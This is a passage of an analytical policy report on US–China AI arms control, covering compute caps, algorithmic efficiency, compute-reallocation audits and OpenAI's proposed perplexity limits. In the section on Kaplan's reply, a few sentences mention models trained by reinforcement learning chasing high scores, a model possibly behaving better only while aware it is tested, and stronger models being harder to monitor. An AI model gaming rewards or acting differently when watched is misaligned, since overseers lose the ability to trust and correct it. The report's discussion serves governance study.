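Friedman doesn't think counting chips is the main obstacle, because better verification can't produce a deal if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. The American and Chinese governments could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who gains from a slowdown. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But an agreement that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

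Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that in arms control generally, both sides have to be open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it. It draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who shaped American thinking about nuclear deterrence, to describe the tension between the benefits rivals could share by cooperating and each one's wish for the best terms.

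Coe and Vaynman disagree with Friedman about which obstacle comes first. They argue that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, by agreeing on an unequal limit instead of paying for a race. In their model, some deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing useful to a rival. The naval treaty supports both views. Easy monitoring made it possible, as Coe and Vaynman say, but Japan left when it no longer accepted its share. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest for a long agreement between countries whose relative power is changing.

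He also doubts that either government could carry out Plan A. In the United States, private companies own the data centers and could bring claims in court, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct companies more easily but would find it harder to let outsiders audit its military-linked sites. Its leaders may understand the dangers of advanced AI and still prefer weaker systems that they control. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are part of the chip supply chain, would want something in return for cooperating.

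Friedman adds that the necessary monitoring technology is far from ready. By the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems don't exist yet, and core work on inspecting hardware and protecting secrets has not started or has fallen behind. The scenario allows about three years to go from prototypes to a count of nearly all the world's AI compute.

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if American voters and officials came to believe superintelligence was near, the government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands and negotiate with China. Government ownership might make a limit easier to enforce, but by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, it would also make inspections of American data centers more sensitive.

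Plan A proposes an agreement that its own authors don't expect to happen. According to Friedman, they individually put its chances at 3 to 15 percent, and they estimate a 48 percent chance that it would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be a little over 6 percent a year. Together, these estimates imply only about a 2 to 8 percent chance that the agreement happens and lasts a decade without collapsing or suffering serious damage.

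These odds apply to a very ambitious agreement. A simple cap on compute wouldn't require companies to publish their research or move their data centers abroad, but it would still fix each side's share, which Friedman considers the hardest part. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons without much military value, and both governments think AI is extremely valuable. On the other hand, they also find that agreements are easier when few countries need to take part, and the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute.

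Friedman suggests starting with smaller steps: advance notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centers, hotlines, joint tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and some relief from export controls in exchange for good conduct. Early concessions should be reversible, and the agreement should survive a change of leaders. These steps wouldn't limit either side's compute, but access to civilian data centers could let each side practice counting the other's chips before much depended on the result.

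### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

The two governments have begun with talks and a hotline, two of the easiest items on such a list. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the launch of the dialogue.

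Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days later and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", as Xiong (2026) reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. The phrase here covers relations in general, including trade, drug enforcement and online fraud.

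The most specific commitment is that humans will take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how this would work. The commitment would be very hard to verify, since an inspector can't tell from a missile launch whether a person or a program chose the target.

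The two countries are still competing on chips. The United States tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improvement in relations. Bessent said afterward that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters story carried by bdnews24. He also said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, and that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own.

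## What would a limit on compute leave free to grow?

Even if the United States and China both kept to a cap on chips, their AI could continue to improve. Researchers would keep finding algorithms that get more out of each chip, and owners could shift chips from serving customers to developing stronger models. Inspectors who only counted chips would notice neither change. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting AI capability directly. That would cover some of what a chip cap misses, but capability is much harder to check from outside.

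### The same chips with better algorithms

Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number:

effective compute = compute stock × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency, which Epoch AI calls "software efficiency", rises when a developer can reach the same capability with less compute.

Suppose an agreement holds a country's AI compute at 5 million H100-equivalents while its algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After one year, the country can do work that would have required 15 million with the old algorithms, and after two years, 45 million. Inspectors still count 5 million, although the country's effective compute has grown ninefold.

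The freeze would still slow the country down. The world's stock of compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. With the stock frozen, a tenfold increase would take about 25 months instead of 12.

If both sides' algorithms improved at the same rate, the balance between them wouldn't change. But suppose both have 5 million H100-equivalents, and one side's algorithmic efficiency triples each year while the other's doubles. The first side would have 2.25 times as much effective compute after two years, and 7.6 times as much after five. A cap on chips would therefore give each government a stronger reason to compete over algorithms and keep them secret. The real gap would probably be smaller, because algorithms spread through publications, departing staff and theft.

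### How fast algorithms improve

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language-model algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar figure, about 3.5-fold a year, from the length of the software tasks AI can handle. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose task length doubles with every fourfold rise in effective compute, and task length quadruples in a year. Effective compute must then have risen sixteenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so algorithms would account for the remaining 3.2-fold (16 ÷ 5).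 This method also captures improvements in the later stages of training, which the estimate by Ho and colleagues leaves out. Its weak point is that the link between compute and task length comes from only two families of models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold over about a decade, compared with 22,000-fold for Ho and colleagues. Those totals work out to about 2.25-fold and 2.7-fold a year. Most of the gain in the 2025 estimate came from switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone was worth about 350-fold. Because so much of the gain came from one invention, the yearly average is a poor guide to progress in any particular year.

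The same paper finds that the gains depend on the size of the training run. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the decade, or about 1.35-fold a year, while hardware improved faster.

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures relevant to how fast algorithms are improving. OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so algorithms haven't necessarily improved seven times faster.

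*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong commenter, offers a more ordinary explanation for the sudden drop in loss. It suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the drop is mostly delayed progress. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 also reports, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that METR found a broad index of capabilities had not accelerated to the same degree.

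Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Those chips would make up less than 3 percent of the compute that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

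backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that this looks bad for agreements that rely on counting chips. Plan A, for example, would make algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have needed more. Even so, a cap of several million chips would hardly restrict single training runs of this size. It would have to restrict the research that makes such efficient runs possible, or the number of copies of the resulting model a country can run afterward.

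### Research needs chips too

The main reply to the worry about algorithms is that researchers need compute to find better ones. They try many ideas in experiments, and most fail. If a cap on chips also slows this research, it slows the growth of both terms in the formula for effective compute.

Leading developers behave as if experiments matter. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, when it could have used those chips to serve paying customers. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research even though single training runs are a poor guide to capability. Developers need compute for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

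Researchers may also need large experiments to recognize a good idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A new design might improve efficiency by only 10 percent in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory limited to the small run might discard the design. If many past advances helped only because training runs kept growing, algorithms would improve more slowly under a fixed stock of compute than they have so far.

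Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make AI-driven progress about six times slower, which gives a rough idea of how a freeze would affect progress. If research compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, then after two years a freeze would leave researchers with about a sixth of what they would have had. On Larsen's curve, progress at that point would be about four times slower than if research compute had kept growing, but not necessarily four times slower than today.

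Automation could weaken this effect. Much research on algorithms is intellectual work that AI may take over fairly early, and McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more AIs doing research, which may then find further improvements. In the extreme case, which Davidson calls a software-only intelligence explosion, AI keeps improving its own software without needing more chips, so a cap on the stock of chips wouldn't rule it out.

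Davidson agrees that dependence on scale makes such an explosion less likely, but he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure progress every few months, when the scale has barely changed, so their figures don't exaggerate the gains from algorithms much. If a company instead compared a new algorithm with one from ten years ago at today's scale, much of the measured gain might depend on ten years of growth in compute. Companies haven't published the data that would test his guess.

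OpenAI's recent history doesn't settle whether algorithms would keep improving under a compute cap. If gw is right, its researchers kept improving their methods for two years while pretraining stayed at about the same scale. But the company's total compute was growing very quickly at the time, so they probably had more and more chips for experiments. No leading developer has had to work for years with a fixed stock of chips. A cap would most likely slow algorithmic progress without stopping it.

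### A cap that would have to shrink

To hold effective compute steady, an agreement would have to reduce the stock as fast as algorithms improved:

allowed stock after t years = starting stock ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)ᵗ

This table starts from 5 million H100-equivalents and uses the four rates above, assuming that each stays constant:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute over five years if the stock is fixed | Stock that keeps effective compute steady after five years |
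|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 525-fold | 9,500 |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 21,000 |
| 2.25-fold | 58-fold | 87,000 |
| 1.35-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.1 million |

At any of the faster rates, five years of cuts would reduce a national stock to the size of one or two data centers. A government could probably hide that much compute, so the count would no longer be a good measure of the balance between rivals. The required cut also depends heavily on the rate of progress. If negotiators assumed threefold progress and the true rate was 2.25-fold, they would cut about four times too deep. Deep cuts should also slow research, so the required cuts would probably be smaller than the table shows, but nobody knows by how much.

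Letting chips wear out wouldn't be fast enough. If chips lasted five years and their ages were evenly spread, 60 percent would still work after two years without replacements. Offsetting threefold progress each year would require cutting the stock to 11 percent in that time. Governments would have to shut down or destroy most of their working chips while those chips were becoming more useful.

The threshold for monitoring would also have to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years 16 H100s could do what 144 did before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore predicts that inspectors would have to monitor more compute over time, or a large amount from the start. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already have a similar problem, because they use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide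 which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵, because 10²⁶ misses some very capable models.

A cap that shrinks this fast is not a realistic basis for a long agreement. Negotiators could also restrict research on algorithms, though forbidden research is hard to define and detect. Or they could accept that capability will rise and use the cap to slow the rise or make it less unequal.

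### Equal stocks, unequal races

Two countries with equal stocks of compute can also use them differently. Suppose each has 5 million H100-equivalents. One uses 64 percent of its compute to make its models more capable, while the other uses 19 percent for this and most of the rest to serve customers. The first then uses 3.2 million H100-equivalents to improve its AI, more than three times the second's 950,000, but a chip register would not show this difference.

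Those percentages come from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a November proposal from the AI Futures Project. It has two parts. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, with independent auditors to check them, and would then shift compute away from capabilities research. The example keeps the company's stock the same:

| Use | Before | After |
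|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The published figures fall slightly short of 100 percent. The company in the example would have nearly three times as much compute for its customers, which would make the shift easier to accept than a cut in chips. It would still earn less from future models if its rivals didn't do the same.

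Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. On Larsen's earlier curve, a fall from 64 percent to 15 percent would make progress about three times slower. That would delay an explosion otherwise six months away by about a year, and one otherwise two years away by about four years. The estimate therefore depends on the group's expectation that the critical period is very near.

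They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe. They want governments to spend it setting up a more durable agreement, such as Plan A. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident about its details.

### What auditors would have to check

To count chips, inspectors have to find and identify the hardware. To check how a company uses its compute, they would also need a record of every job the chips ran. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log each job's user, chip type and running time, along with details such as the model and data involved and whether the output feeds into training. A mixture of AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit and publish the share used for each category.

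Sorting the jobs is probably the hardest step. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. That prevents a company from relabeling useful capabilities research as safety work, but it might also discourage some good safety research. They admit that a precise definition is difficult and that many cases would be borderline.

Serving customers isn't always separate from research either. A company may train its next model on customers' conversations, which is why the proposed logs would mark those conversations. Lifland (2026) describes a harder case in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. A company's public model could do AI research for an outside customer, who could then pass the results back to the company. A company could also do its research on a competitor's public model. In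 either case, the company's own chips would show very little research.

Like Baker and colleagues, Lifland wants auditors to look for hidden chips as well as check declared uses. A perfectly accurate log of 90 percent of a company's chips would be of little use if the other 10 percent ran secret research. He therefore thinks nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs both a verified chip inventory and a check on how the chips are used, including those officially about safeguards or delays to training.

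Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle to sharing such detailed logs between governments than between a company and its own auditors. An auditor that both sides trusted could examine the logs and release only the percentages, but the United States and China would first have to agree on one. Military work would be even harder to include.

Companies may start reporting on their AI research voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how AI companies allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic has published its first figures and plans to let outside evaluators check them from inside the company. This would give governments some practice with such checks before they tried to include them in a treaty, though only with a company that had volunteered.

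A limit on research compute has the advantage of slowing the search for better algorithms. If an agreement only delayed large training runs, researchers could keep making discoveries. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump when training resumed, or that a rival could steal. But moving chips from research to serving customers creates a hardware overhang. A country that used most of its chips to serve customers could switch them to research as soon as it left the agreement, whereas a country that had destroyed those chips would have to replace them first.

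### Limiting capability itself

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach, in which AI laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). As a common measure, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended eight days earlier.

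Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece (the pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss that METR analyzed. Lower is better. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

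Perplexity is an appealing measure because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. A limit on perplexity would still apply to a laboratory that reached it with a tenth of the usual compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that perplexity is better than compute for this reason. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that developers mainly harness that intelligence afterward.

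Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's unreleased November model scored 0.732. At the pace since early 2026, about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.7 in two and a half months. At the earlier pace of 0.022 a year, it would take about 17 months. A first limit near 0.7 would therefore have to come very soon to matter. Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set the limit, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

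Scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the second model's score will be one-third lower. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. The test would probably have to score whole passages instead of tokens.

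### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic published its own loss figures on December 4. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI's figures show how much this can matter:

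| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. This is a serious problem for a limit meant to stop the most dangerous model, though loss still has some use because it tends to improve along with capability over longer periods.

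Kaplan also thinks loss would be easy to manipulate, as 机器之心 explains. For example, a company could change how it finishes pretraining so that its loss looked worse but the final model was just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produced the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. They expect competent auditors to catch obvious tricks like this, but they think some cases would be unclear. For instance, a company might switch to a training method that made perplexity less meaningful.

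Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because it can teach models to chase high scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated alignment audit, models built on larger pretrained bases showed somewhat less misaligned behavior, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary. Fable also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the test. A model with a stronger base could also be harder to monitor, because it may need to write out less of its reasoning.

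Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a laboratory under a loss limit could also spend the time finding better training methods, which is the overhang problem again. Larsen and colleagues also suspect that current pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with more reinforcement learning. They still support a perplexity limit as a start, since it would gain some time and companies could improve the rules later, but they prefer limits that also slow research.

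Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, and independent evaluators inside the companies. This would cover more of what matters than either perplexity or a chip count, but it would require much more access.

In an agreement between rival governments, inspectors could run any such test only on models they knew about, so a state with undeclared chips could train a stronger model and never submit it. A perplexity limit also wouldn't restrict how many copies of a permitted model each side could run, so the side with more chips could still run more.
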